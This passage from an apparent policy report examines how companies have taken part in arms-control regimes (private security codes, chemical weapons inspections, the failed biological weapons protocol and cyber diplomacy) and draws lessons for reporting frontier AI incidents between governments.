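A purchasing rule affects only companies that want to sell to the buyers who apply it. The Wagner group, a Russian company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, never joined the association. Its clients were the Russian state and governments that wanted fighters, and they had no reason to ask for proof of restraint. Russia did not help draft the Montreux Document and does not belong to the association. After Wagner's mutiny in June 2023, President Putin said that the state had fully financed the group. That makes it harder for Russia to disown Wagner's conduct, although funding alone does not prove that the state instructed or controlled the group.

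Only ten governments had joined the association by April 2026, while 61 states support the Montreux Document. The association's staff conceded to the board that years of trying different approaches had brought limited results. Governments may see little to gain from joining, since they can require their contractors to be members without joining themselves.

China helped draft the Montreux Document but has not joined ICoCA. However, ICoCA's *Promoting Responsible Private Security* lists at least one Chinese security company, Hanwei International, as a member. A Chinese company has therefore agreed to answer to a board that includes an American official. Beijing might well forbid a leading AI developer to do the same, because training frontier models is much more sensitive than guarding buildings.

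### What could take the place of procurement in AI

An AI version would have one text in which states accept duties to each other, such as passing on warnings of serious incidents, and another in which developers promise to report those incidents to their own governments. The commitments developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit could be a starting point for the second text. The hard part is finding something developers want enough to accept outside checks in return.

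Government contracts are the obvious way to get AI companies to join. Washington and Beijing could each require membership from their own suppliers, so neither would have to deal with the other's companies. But the State Department could choose among many security companies, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an army that wanted the best model would be tempted to waive the rule. Losing a government contract would also matter less to a developer with millions of other customers than to a company that guards embassies. The condition would have to apply to the whole company, because a contract that covered only the model being sold would miss incidents with models the developer uses internally.

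Governments would probably have more influence through access to computing power. Frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips, and a government could make membership a condition for buying them or for running a large data centre. The condition would apply even before a developer had a product to sell. The two governments would each have to impose it at home, because an American condition on chips for Chinese developers would look like another export control.

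A state could also require membership by law, as Switzerland does. Membership would then not depend on buyers, but the developer would be close to an implementer.

Whichever lever governments chose, they would have to decide how far down the supply chain to apply it. Many businesses build products on models that they neither train nor host, and one of them might be the first to notice an incident. The security industry has not solved a similar problem. In April 2026, ICoCA still listed oversight of certified companies' smaller subcontractors among its priorities.

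## Chemical and drug companies in weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical plants to international inspectors. Only states are parties. Companies implement it, because each state is supposed to pass a law that makes its companies report what they produce and let the inspectors in. Chemical makers nevertheless helped design the system and lobbied for it. In the 1990s, American drug companies resisted inspections under a planned protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

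Both cases concern arms bans backed by inspections, which are more intrusive than most CBMs. But the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) calls the chemical inspections a confidence-building measure, because they help states show they are meeting their obligations.

### How chemical makers came to support the ban

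In 1978 the US delegation to the chemical weapons talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading American trade body, to advise it. Tucker (1998) writes in *Strengthening the BWC* that the arrangement lasted several years and that associations from Australia, Japan and Western Europe advised their own delegations. The American association strongly influenced the rules on confidentiality and on what inspectors may see.

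Chemical companies were long divided over inspections, which would bring foreign officials into private plants. Governments therefore held trial inspections. In 1986, Australia submitted a paper on one in its chemical industry, according to the CBW Events catalogue. Rosenberg notes in *Allergic Reaction* that the United States and many other countries also ran trials during the negotiations. Before any treaty bound its government, a company that hosted a trial could learn what inspectors would ask and which secrets they might pick up.

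The chemical industry also needed to repair its reputation. Iraq and Iran had been accused of using poison gas on each other, and the West German firm Imhausen had helped Libya build a suspected chemical weapons plant at Rabta. A conference volume from Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP (1991) treats the Rabta crisis as proof that trade in chemical plants and raw materials had spread the means of making chemical weapons widely.

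In September 1989, Australia hosted a conference of governments and chemical makers in Canberra. Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers declared their abhorrence of chemical warfare and called for a treaty that would destroy all stockpiles and weapons plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had spent months negotiating the text. The last holdouts were from developing countries, which worried that a ban would slow their economic growth. The newspaper counted 70 governments at the conference, while Australia's prime minister mentioned 65 (Hawke, 1989).

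The companies at the Canberra conference were supporters, because they endorsed a goal but took on no duties. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, Bernauer's guide to the talks, links the conference with the rapid progress of 1989. But the talks were already moving, so the companies' pledge may have been as much a result of that progress as a cause.

Industry support probably mattered most during US ratification. The Chemical Manufacturers Association gave the finished treaty its "unqualified support", which Tucker calls crucial to the Senate's consent. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds, so a modest loss of support could have defeated it. However, Tucker made this claim while arguing that the government should consult drug companies in the same way, and he gives no evidence of which senators the association persuaded.

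The companies had a commercial reason to want ratification. The Convention forbids its members to trade the two most tightly controlled groups of chemicals with countries outside it. If the United States had stayed out, American companies would have lost their customers and suppliers for those chemicals in every member state.

### From a plant's declaration to the inspection report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and for peaceful industry. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) sets out the criteria. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons materials.

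| Category | Chemicals | British organisations declaring in 2025 | Inspections in Britain, 2025 | Inspections worldwide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Some legitimate uses, but no large commercial output | 9 | 0 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Significant legitimate uses and large commercial output | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Other plants | Unscheduled organic chemicals in large amounts | 66 | 3 | 130 |

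The worldwide figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and the British ones from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Britain's Schedule 1 site belongs to the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. Another 253 British organisations reported smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. The government reports these amounts to the OPCW only as national totals.

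A company in England that makes 300 tonnes a year of an unscheduled organic chemical has to declare the plant because its output is above the 200-tonne threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents or mustard gas.

The company enters the previous year's production in a secure government database because the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires it to. The international duty belongs to Britain, since under article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention "[e]ach State Party shall make annual declarations" (quoted in OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Britain must submit its figures within 90 days of the end of the year, and in 2025 it submitted them on 18 March.

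The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit. In 2025 it visited three British plants among 66 declaring organisations, so the company might expect inspectors about once in twenty years. Under the Convention's Verification Annex, the OPCW gives the government at least 120 hours' notice of a visit to this kind of plant, and the inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The inspectors compare the plant with the declaration and look for signs of scheduled chemicals. At one of the three plants visited in 2025, they also took and analysed samples.

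A company might have a secret production method that has nothing to do with weapons. To protect such secrets, inspectors and the host country negotiate how much the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. According to Tucker, a plant manager can, for example, switch off computers, lock up documents, drape cloth over sensitive equipment and specify where inspectors may take samples. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' question another way. If the company covers a reactor, for instance, it might offer a sample from the reactor's outlet pipe. The inspectors could then check for a nerve-agent ingredient without learning how the reactor works.

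The inspectors write a factual report within ten days of the visit. The British government can add comments before the report goes to the OPCW's director-general. If the inspectors found a discrepancy, the OPCW would raise it with the government, which would have to deal with the company under British law. The five inspections in Britain in 2025, including one at a site for old chemical weapons, left no unresolved issues.

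Companies' secrets also need protection after the inspectors leave. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes a policy under which states must disclose enough to show compliance and the OPCW protects what it receives. Britain sends its declarations through an encrypted exchange system. The OPCW has to guard against spies as well as careless staff. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails and at least one advanced malware campaign.

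The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the 2027 figure as a return to an earlier level. In March 2026 the director-general warned that the OPCW might not complete that year's plan, because of poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several member states.

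### Where the system depends on governments

If a government does not pass the necessary law, inspectors cannot inspect its companies. The United States ratified the Convention in 1997 but was slow to declare its industrial sites. European countries therefore received close to 60% of industry inspections in 1998, according to the Acronym Institute, and complained. Other members insisted that inspectors make first visits to American plants before returning to plants elsewhere. The American chemical industry had strongly backed the treaty, but inspectors still needed the government to declare the sites.

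Some states still lack comprehensive laws to carry out the Convention. Of 24 states in a UN conference on the Middle East, the OPCW counted 14 with comprehensive laws, five with partial laws and five with none. Two of the five with none had not joined the Convention.

A government can also lie about its weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW, which implements the convention, could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and it later concluded that the Assad government had repeatedly tried to mislead it. By March 2026 it had resolved only seven of 26 outstanding questions about Syria's declarations, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme.

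Under the Convention, any member that suspects cheating can request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. As of October 2025, no state had requested one. Governments may fear retaliation, or may not want to reveal the intelligence behind their suspicions.

### The drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

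The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would require states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept some visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. Some drug companies grow dangerous microbes to make vaccines, so the protocol would have affected them directly. Dando's *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* notes that the negotiators' mandate required them to protect commercial secrets.

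PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, endorsed the aim of the protocol in 1996 but would accept inspections only if a state had alleged a violation and three-quarters of a governing council had voted to proceed. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on which information was secret. The chemical treaty is much less favourable to companies. They receive routine visits, and a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote blocks it.

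PhRMA's representative Gillian Woollett told Seachrist, a biotechnology reporter, that the association favoured "a good protocol" and that a bad one would only create a false sense of security. One practical objection was to a proposal that would have made companies declare the exact number of fermenters (the tanks in which they grow microbes) in a plant. An industry source told Seachrist that nobody could guarantee that number on any given day, and that an innocent error could bring in inspectors.

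In January 1998 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise that opposed random visits but accepted a limited number of compulsory visits to clear up errors or gaps in declarations. A simple majority of the council could authorise an investigation. PhRMA complained that even a visit to clear up an error could damage a company's reputation. The government had not consulted PhRMA on the new position, and Tucker warned that the resulting mistrust could derail ratification in the Senate.

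The proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention was never adopted. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

### Company pressure and the government's own objections

Mahley's reasons, published as the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), included protecting trade secrets. He said that even a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market and its potential profit. But he gave more space to three other concerns. First, the United States had thousands or tens of thousands of sites that could be relevant, so inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random list. Second, declarations and visits could expose the American biodefence programme. Third, some states wanted the protocol to end the export controls that Western countries coordinated.

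At a press conference that day, published as the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), a reporter asked how far industry lobbying had driven the decision. Mahley denied that it had, but acknowledged that the cost to drug companies was part of the government's assessment.

There is good evidence that the companies' wishes affected the draft. The 1998 American position ruled out random visits, as PhRMA wanted, and required a vote before an investigation. Rosenberg, who supported the protocol, writes that the 2001 draft barred inspectors from taking samples on ordinary visits, let the host country control access and exempted most drug plants from declaration. She attributes the first two provisions to American demands and says they were what the American biotechnology industry wanted.

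The evidence that the companies caused the rejection is weaker. The Departments of Defense and Energy wanted to limit inspectors' access to protect biodefence and other military work. The Department of Commerce joined them in seeking a less intrusive system. Mahley said that the US government had considered the Biological Weapons Convention unverifiable since 1991, five years before PhRMA set out its position. The Arms Control Association reports that the government said it wanted narrower declarations to protect both its own assessments of the bioterrorist threat and the commercial interests of drug companies.

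Mahley's earlier testimony is also evidence that trade secrets were not the decisive reason. According to Rosenberg, Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had shown that secrets could be protected, and that a biological protocol's effect on American facilities "should be manageable". Ten months later he called the safeguards insufficient. The industry associations avoided taking a public position on the final draft.

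Rosenberg concludes that officials encouraged the companies to complain and used their objections "as a shield" for concerns they did not want to state. She advocated for the protocol and offers no internal documents as proof. But her account fits the record better than an explanation based on industry lobbying alone. The companies probably helped weaken the draft, and officials who already disliked it could then reject it as too weak.

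### Why the two industries took different sides

Chemical makers had a trade incentive to join that drug companies lacked. According to Rosenberg, the 2001 draft had only non-binding guidelines on exports. A drug company could therefore expect to keep its foreign customers even if the United States stayed out. India had proposed that members trade freely with each other and restrict trade only with outsiders. Western governments opposed this because it would have ended their controls on exports to members they suspected of making weapons.

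Secrets were also worth more to the drug companies. PhRMA argued that makers of bulk chemicals had much less to lose, and Tucker cites an estimate that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that produces human insulin were worth more than $1 billion. An inspector who took a few cells of the microbe might leave with much of what made the product valuable. However, drug companies already admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their products. The United States reported no trial visits during the talks, but other countries reported twelve and concluded from all of them that companies could protect their secrets.

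The two industries had different reputations. After Rabta, a chemical company could improve its standing by supporting a ban. Few people suspected Western drug companies of making germ weapons, and PhRMA feared that an inspection would create suspicion. It preferred inspections only after an accusation. Although an accusation does more harm than a routine visit, PhRMA assumed that nobody would ever find enough evidence to justify such an inspection at a legitimate company.

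The technical difference between chemical and biological weapons was the hardest to remove. An army needs tons of mustard gas or sarin, and the plants that make them need recognisable equipment to handle corrosive and poisonous materials. By contrast, Tucker estimates that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal of bacteria within weeks. Breweries and vaccine plants use similar equipment, and a government could make the weapon in a small, undeclared laboratory.

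Supporters of the protocol answered that it did not have to catch every cheat. Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, argued that visits would scare weapons makers away from declared commercial plants, where they could most easily buy equipment without attracting attention. They would then have to build secret sites, which would cost more and might be discovered. Through careful record checks, UN inspectors in Iraq also found that the country could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria. Those inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, though, so their success is limited evidence that its weaker visits would work.

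Rosenberg says European drug companies cooperated with governments that supported the protocol, although many belonged to the same multinational groups as American firms. Technology or secrets alone therefore don't easily explain the companies' positions, and government policy seems to have influenced what they were willing to accept. In the United States, too, more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the industry designed trial inspections for CSIS, a Washington research institute, after the protocol had failed.

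### Which conditions hold for frontier developers

Frontier AI developers, like drug companies, have valuable secrets, and a copied model could be worth as much to a rival as a stolen microbe. A form of managed access could still work for an AI incident. The developer might hide its training methods and the model but let an inspector run agreed searches on the logs. The inspector would have to trust that the logs were complete, which is harder to check than whether a sample came from the right pipe.

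Detection in AI resembles detection in chemistry in some ways and in biology in others. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which few companies can afford, so a government could list the sites much as it lists chemical plants. Britain's chemical authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, far more than the number of frontier developers in any country. Once a model exists, however, detection is harder, as it is in biology, because somebody who has stolen the model can run it in places that no government has listed, and a developer can conceal an incident by deleting records.

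These limits would matter less for a confidence-building measure than for a ban, because a government's warning about an AI incident can prevent a misunderstanding even if that government sometimes fails to send one. In the biological talks, supporters wanted more openness, while the United States complained that the draft could not reliably expose cheating. Negotiators on AI would avoid some of that argument by agreeing at the start whether they were trying to increase openness or expose cheating.

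A developer's reputation could make it more or less willing to support a reporting system. A developer whose model is already publicly known to have caused harm may gain from supporting one, as the chemical makers did. A developer with a clean record may worry that a report will make it look more dangerous than a competitor that stays silent. Routine reports from every developer, including reports that nothing had happened, would carry less stigma than reports made only after an accusation.

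The trade penalty is the hardest condition to reproduce. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips or computing services to countries outside it, but this would only work if the members controlled most of the supply. It would do little to keep the United States and China in a two-party agreement, since either could end it by leaving.

Governments have more control over when they consult companies and when they pass the necessary laws. American officials consulted the chemical makers 19 years before ratification, but did not consult the drug companies on the 1998 proposals. Companies that are consulted early can use their advice to narrow their own duties. American declarations were late after 1997 because legislation had been left until last. The same delay could cause problems with AI. If a government promised to report every serious AI incident before it had passed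 a law requiring developers to disclose them, a developer that stayed silent could put the government in breach of its promise.

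## Technology companies in cyber diplomacy

The chemical and drug companies reacted to treaties that governments had proposed, but in February 2017 Microsoft proposed one itself. Its president, Brad Smith, told a security conference in San Francisco that governments should adopt a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. According to a comment in the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *geneva convention* (2017), such an invitation from an internet company would have been unthinkable only two years earlier.

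Since then, technology companies have written pledges, endorsed a text alongside states and publicly accused governments of attacks. They have had much less success getting into the UN talks where states negotiate CBMs for cyberspace.

### The Digital Geneva Convention

*The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (Smith, 2017) proposed a treaty, an investigating body and an industry pledge. Under the treaty, governments would promise not to attack companies or critical infrastructure, not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. The reporting requirement puts the treaty closer to an arms limit than to a CBM, because attackers often break in through flaws that the maker doesn't know about. It would also have suited Microsoft, Smith's employer, which would have received reports of flaws in its own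 products.

The investigating body would bring together experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to examine particular attacks and publish the evidence about which state was responsible. Smith compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Technology companies would act as "a neutral Digital Switzerland", helping customers everywhere and attacking none. Smith likened their role to that of the Red Cross. CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017) reports that in November 2017 he compared them to medics who treat anyone who is injured.

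One of Smith's own examples undercuts the comparison with the ICRC. A state-linked group had registered internet addresses that included Microsoft's trademarks. Microsoft went to a US federal court, obtained orders and took control of the addresses. By early 2017 it had taken down 60 of them in 49 countries and could disrupt a new one within 24 hours. Victims in many countries benefited. But Microsoft's power to act came from an American court, while the ICRC gets its access to prisoners from treaties that nearly every state has joined.

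Governments were polite about the idea, but no state has put the convention forward for negotiation. Smith (2017) wrote in April that he was encouraged by his talks with officials, and he welcomed a G7 declaration on the need for international norms. But the G7 includes neither Russia nor China, and norms are voluntary.

*Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a commentary in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, argued that the industry pledge was the most likely of the proposals to succeed, because companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than states can agree on a treaty. That prediction was right, as the pledge came 14 months after Smith's speech and states have not created the treaty or the investigating body.

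Microsoft wanted a binding treaty to restrain what states do to companies and their customers. Russia's delegation, too, was still pressing for legally binding agreements at the UN in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian information security association. The technology industry opposes the treaty that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have proposed, arguing that it would give governments sweeping powers over the internet.

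### A pledge without a referee

In April 2018, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco were among them, as were Help Net Security's *Top tech firms pledge not to help governments launch cyberattacks* examples Symantec, Telefónica and Trend Micro. Amazon, Apple and Google were not, and no founding signatory was Russian or Chinese. The signatories made four promises:

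- **Stronger defence:** protect all customers everywhere, whatever the attacker's motive.
- **No offence:** do not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises, and guard products against tampering.
- **Capacity building:** give users, customers and developers the information and tools to protect themselves.
- **Collective response:** work with each other and with like-minded groups to share information about threats and flaws.

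The second promise is narrower than the one Smith had suggested five months earlier, that companies would not help any government attack "anyone anywhere". The signed version protects only the "innocent", a word it does not define. A signatory could argue that it may help attack a criminal gang or a foreign military network. On its website, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord now summarises the promise as "not knowingly undermining the security of the online environment", although its 2026 report also repeats the original wording.

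Nobody audits the Accord's signatories or rules on complaints about them. The association for private security companies does both, though slowly. The Accord's signatories do not have to answer to each other or to any government, so they are supporters rather than parties.

Outsiders also find it hard to test the promise, because governments normally keep requests for help with an attack secret. The closest public test concerned surveillance. In August 2025 journalists reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and the next month cut off some of the unit's services, citing its own terms of service. A company can refuse a government customer, but Microsoft set the rule, judged the evidence and chose the penalty itself, and it acted only after the press reports.

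The Cybersecurity Tech Accord has 150 signatories, according to its 2026 report. It already claimed more than 150 in July 2022, so it has stopped growing. About 60% of the signatories are from North America and 30% are from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The Asia-Pacific region accounts for 5%, or seven or eight companies.

### The Paris Call

States can't join the Tech Accord, but they can endorse the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, as can companies and civil society groups. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it in November 2018. Its nine principles include protecting critical infrastructure, preventing the theft of intellectual property, promoting CBMs in cyberspace, and stopping companies and other private actors from "hacking back" at their attackers.

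When a company signs the same text as a state, it gains the same standing, but the text leaves unclear who has to do what. A government can outlaw hacking back, which a company can only refrain from doing, and a software maker can repair a flaw that a government can only report. Governments and industry avoided this problem with private military companies by writing separate texts for states and firms.

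About 80 states and several hundred companies have endorsed the Paris Call. The United States did not join until November 2021, and Russia and China have never joined, so the Call does little to make the main rivals more predictable to each other. In 2021 supporters formed six working groups, which produced advice on subjects such as the UN negotiations. But the Call has no procedure for checking whether supporters keep to its principles or for handling their complaints about each other.

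Britain and France have since tried the two-text design for cyberspace. Their Pall Mall Process on the sale of hacking tools produced a code for states in April 2025, and industry guidelines are in preparation. Early results are discouraging. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord cites a study by Ukraine's parliament and the Economic Security Council of Ukraine that found little evidence of changed behaviour in any state that had signed the code. Spyware companies were still present, or had technical infrastructure, in seven of those states, including the United States, France and Germany. Their presence proves little by itself, since the code does not ban the trade, and one year is a short time for governments to change their purchasing and export rules.

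### Microsoft accuses Russia

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft published a report that attributed more than 237 cyber operations against Ukraine to at least six groups aligned with the Russian state. Nearly 40 of these operations destroyed files on hundreds of systems. A second report followed in June. Microsoft (2022) told the UN that the two reports covered "relentless, destructive, state-sponsored cyber operations".

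Microsoft had good reason to think it could see these attacks clearly, because Ukrainian ministries and companies used its software and it was helping to defend their networks. A government trying to trace the same attacks might have had to ask Microsoft for the data. But outsiders could not check most of the findings without records that only Microsoft and its customers held. That was why Smith had wanted an independent body to publish the evidence.

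Readers could easily overinterpret such findings. The April report describes a Russian group's attack on a major Ukrainian broadcaster's network on 1 March, the same day a Russian missile hit Kyiv's television tower. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether hackers and soldiers were coordinating such attacks or merely had the same priorities. The difference matters to a defence ministry because, if they are coordinating, the next network intrusion may be a warning of a missile strike.

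The reports probably helped Ukraine and its allies defend themselves, but they were not a confidence-building measure because they made Russia's conduct public before its government had a chance to explain it.

Microsoft also made it harder for Russia to regard the company as neutral when it suspended new sales there in March 2022. Defending Ukrainian customers was consistent with Smith's promise to help victims everywhere, but the suspension was harder to reconcile with his statement that every government, whatever its politics, needed technology it could trust.

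### Russia and Ukraine block each other's organisations

From 2021 to 2025, states discussed cyber norms and CBMs in a UN working group open to all members. In April 2022, after months of negotiation, they agreed on how to admit outsiders. Organisations with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council could attend. Any other organisation, including a company, could attend only if no state objected.

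The first results came in July, when the working group accredited 54 of the 86 organisations that had registered under this rule, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. The 32 blocked organisations included Microsoft, the London think tank Chatham House and FIRST, the global association of teams that respond to cyberattacks. States also blocked the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which protested in *Industry Perspective Rejected* that it was hard to imagine a forum that could benefit more from its participation.

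Russia made 27 of the objections, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count. Ukraine blocked a few applicants based in Russia, including the security company Kaspersky and MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains diplomats. Pytlak (2022) reports in *Consensus, multilateralism, and cyber peace* that Ukraine said it objected because these organisations had a relationship with the Russian government. Russia gave no reason at the time.

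In a December statement to the working group, the Russian Federation (2022) said that some supposedly independent businesses, NGOs and academics "fulfill political orders" and distort facts. It cited a Harvard index of national cyber power, which it said portrayed Russia as an organiser of attacks. It complained that companies and NGOs were repeating such findings, and that other countries were blocking organisations merely because of where they came from.

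Russia's objections fit a general policy against Western organisations better than a grievance against Microsoft. Microsoft's report on Ukraine had appeared only weeks earlier, in June, which suggests retaliation, but the Russian statement did not mention the company, and Russia also blocked incident responders that do purely technical work.

Ukraine's reason is more useful for writing admission rules because it can be tested, though few large technology companies would pass easily. Microsoft was defending Ukrainian government networks and sold software to many other governments, including its own. If having a government as a customer disqualifies a company, few companies with relevant knowledge will be eligible for the talks. Negotiators could ask only whether a government can tell the company what to say.

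The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI contrasts companies' practical work in 2022, such as providing computing hardware and software services, with the efforts to keep them out of the UN talks. The blocked companies could still submit papers, and Microsoft argued in its paper that states should stop treating confidence-building measures as a matter for states alone. It wanted contact points in industry as well as government, and suggested that companies could help governments understand a particular product's security protections.

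### A directory for states and a partnership measure

The working group's most concrete CBM was a global directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state can name a diplomat, a technical expert or both, for other states to contact about a serious cyber incident. Suppose a government finds that someone is attacking its power grid from servers in another country. Its contact can ask that country's contact whether officials there know about the attack and can help stop it, before anyone assumes that the other government ordered it.

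Companies are not in the directory. If a private cloud provider runs the servers, the foreign contact has to find the right person at the provider and wait for a reply. In 2022 the working group's chair asked whether companies and technical bodies could build a parallel directory. Microsoft replied that this would be worthwhile only if it were connected to the states' efforts.

The state-only version has support on both sides. Russia wants to improve it, according to NAIIS. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, from the research project EU Cyber Direct, lists turning it into a working tool for crisis communication among the most plausible near-term results of the UN's cyber talks. Support from rivals is an advantage for a confidence-building measure, and adding companies from only one side could put that support at risk.

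Technical experts already have their own network. FIRST told the UN in July 2026 that it had 874 member teams in 118 countries, some in governments and some in companies, and that such teams routinely exchange information during incidents, often informally. It asked states not to politicize that cooperation. But FIRST had suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, so even a technical network may lose contact with one side in the kind of crisis where contact matters most.

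In 2016 the 57 states of the OSCE, which include Russia and the United States, expanded their set of cyber CBMs to 16. The fourteenth gives companies a role without requiring states to admit one another's companies. States voluntarily promote public–private partnerships, within their own laws, and develop ways to exchange good practice in responding to common threats. Each government chooses which companies it deals with, then shares what it has learned with other governments.

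This arrangement avoids the accreditation fight because no state has to accept a rival's company as a participant. It also requires very little, since a state could meet with its telephone companies once a year and say it had complied. The measure sets no minimum for what the companies tell their government or what the government passes on, and it gives the companies no right to speak to other states.

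### The permanent mechanism in 2026

A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, replaced the working group. The rules published by the UN disarmament office, UNODA, commit states to engage with businesses and other outsiders in a "systematic, sustained, and substantive manner". Accredited companies can attend the main sessions, speak in slots set aside for them and submit papers, but the rules make outsiders' role "strictly consultative" and reserve negotiation and decisions for states.

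A single objection can still keep a company out. The objecting state is invited to explain its objection but does not have to. The chair then consults for up to three months, and the member states can overrule the objection only by consensus, which the objecting state can block. Canada and Chile had proposed a majority vote as a last resort, with the support of 41 states, according to the Berlin think tank interface. The final rules did not include such a vote.

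The result was worse for outsiders than in 2022. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) counts 50 blocked organisations among 92 applicants and attributes 43 of the objections to Russia. Cybersecurity companies were among those blocked. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for blocked organisations, but the EU's figure in *EU Statement* (EEAS, 2026) is an even higher share, 43 of 70 applicants. Microsoft and the Tech Accord signed the *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (Global Partners Digital, 2026), which called the number of objections unprecedented. The chair's consultations changed no state's position, according to EU Cyber Direct.

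UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that some states defended the objections, replying that the agreed rules allow them and that they help to keep politics out of the discussions. The rules, which all states accepted, do allow objections, but it is harder to see how unexplained objections to more than half the applicants reduce politics.

Fourteen accredited organisations spoke for four minutes each at the July 2026 session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). They included IMQ Intuity, an Italian company that tests its clients' defences with simulated attacks, but none of the large software or cloud companies. States had blocked FIRST, Chatham House and MGIMO in 2022, but all three spoke at this session, so a refusal is not necessarily permanent.

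Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that the exclusions hurt poorer states most. The US government can readily consult Microsoft's engineers, while a small country may have no comparable company and depends on hearing experts at the UN. This is a stronger argument for admitting companies than the companies' own wish to be heard, though it is weakened by the fact that the companies that speak come from only a few rich countries.

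Companies may have a better chance of taking part in the mechanism's two informal groups, which are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. One will discuss threats to critical infrastructure, and the other training and technical capacity. According to UNODA, the rules for the first group provide for "technical experts and other stakeholders" to take part, and the chair has set up a pool of experts who can brief the meetings. The protesting organisations say that objections do not apply to informal meetings. Some delegations answer that the same rules should apply to all meetings, and that expert briefings are only a possibility. The groups can't make decisions, but they can send proposals to the main session, where states decide.

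### Can companies from one bloc build confidence with the other?

The record supports the objection that companies from one bloc can't act as neutral go-betweens. Most signatories of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord are Western. Its 2026 report calls for industry to have more impact in "pushing back against authoritarian visions for cyberspace" and names Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as leading sponsors of cyberattacks. The report also describes American cyber operations in Iran and Venezuela but leaves the United States off that list. A Chinese diplomat would reasonably conclude that the coalition has taken a side, as Ukraine concluded about Kaspersky.

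Home governments can also give companies orders, so a rival state has reason to worry even about a company that sincerely believes it is neutral. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly found flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, which may give the state time to use a flaw before the company repairs it. American companies likewise have to obey American courts.

Companies reply that states cannot do without them because they detect most attacks and repair the damage. Private firms own and run most of the networks under attack. Smith said in 2017 that Microsoft's data centres were connected to more than a billion devices. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system. The aim was to let the companies repair important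 software before attackers had similar tools. Smith and the Tech Accord have an interest in stressing how much governments need companies, but no government has claimed to see as much by itself.

The reply is most convincing about repairs. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, users in Moscow and Beijing can install the fix and benefit from it even if they distrust Microsoft. But the usefulness of an accusation depends on how much its audience trusts the accuser, so the Ukraine reports could help Microsoft's customers and Ukraine's allies without reassuring Russia.

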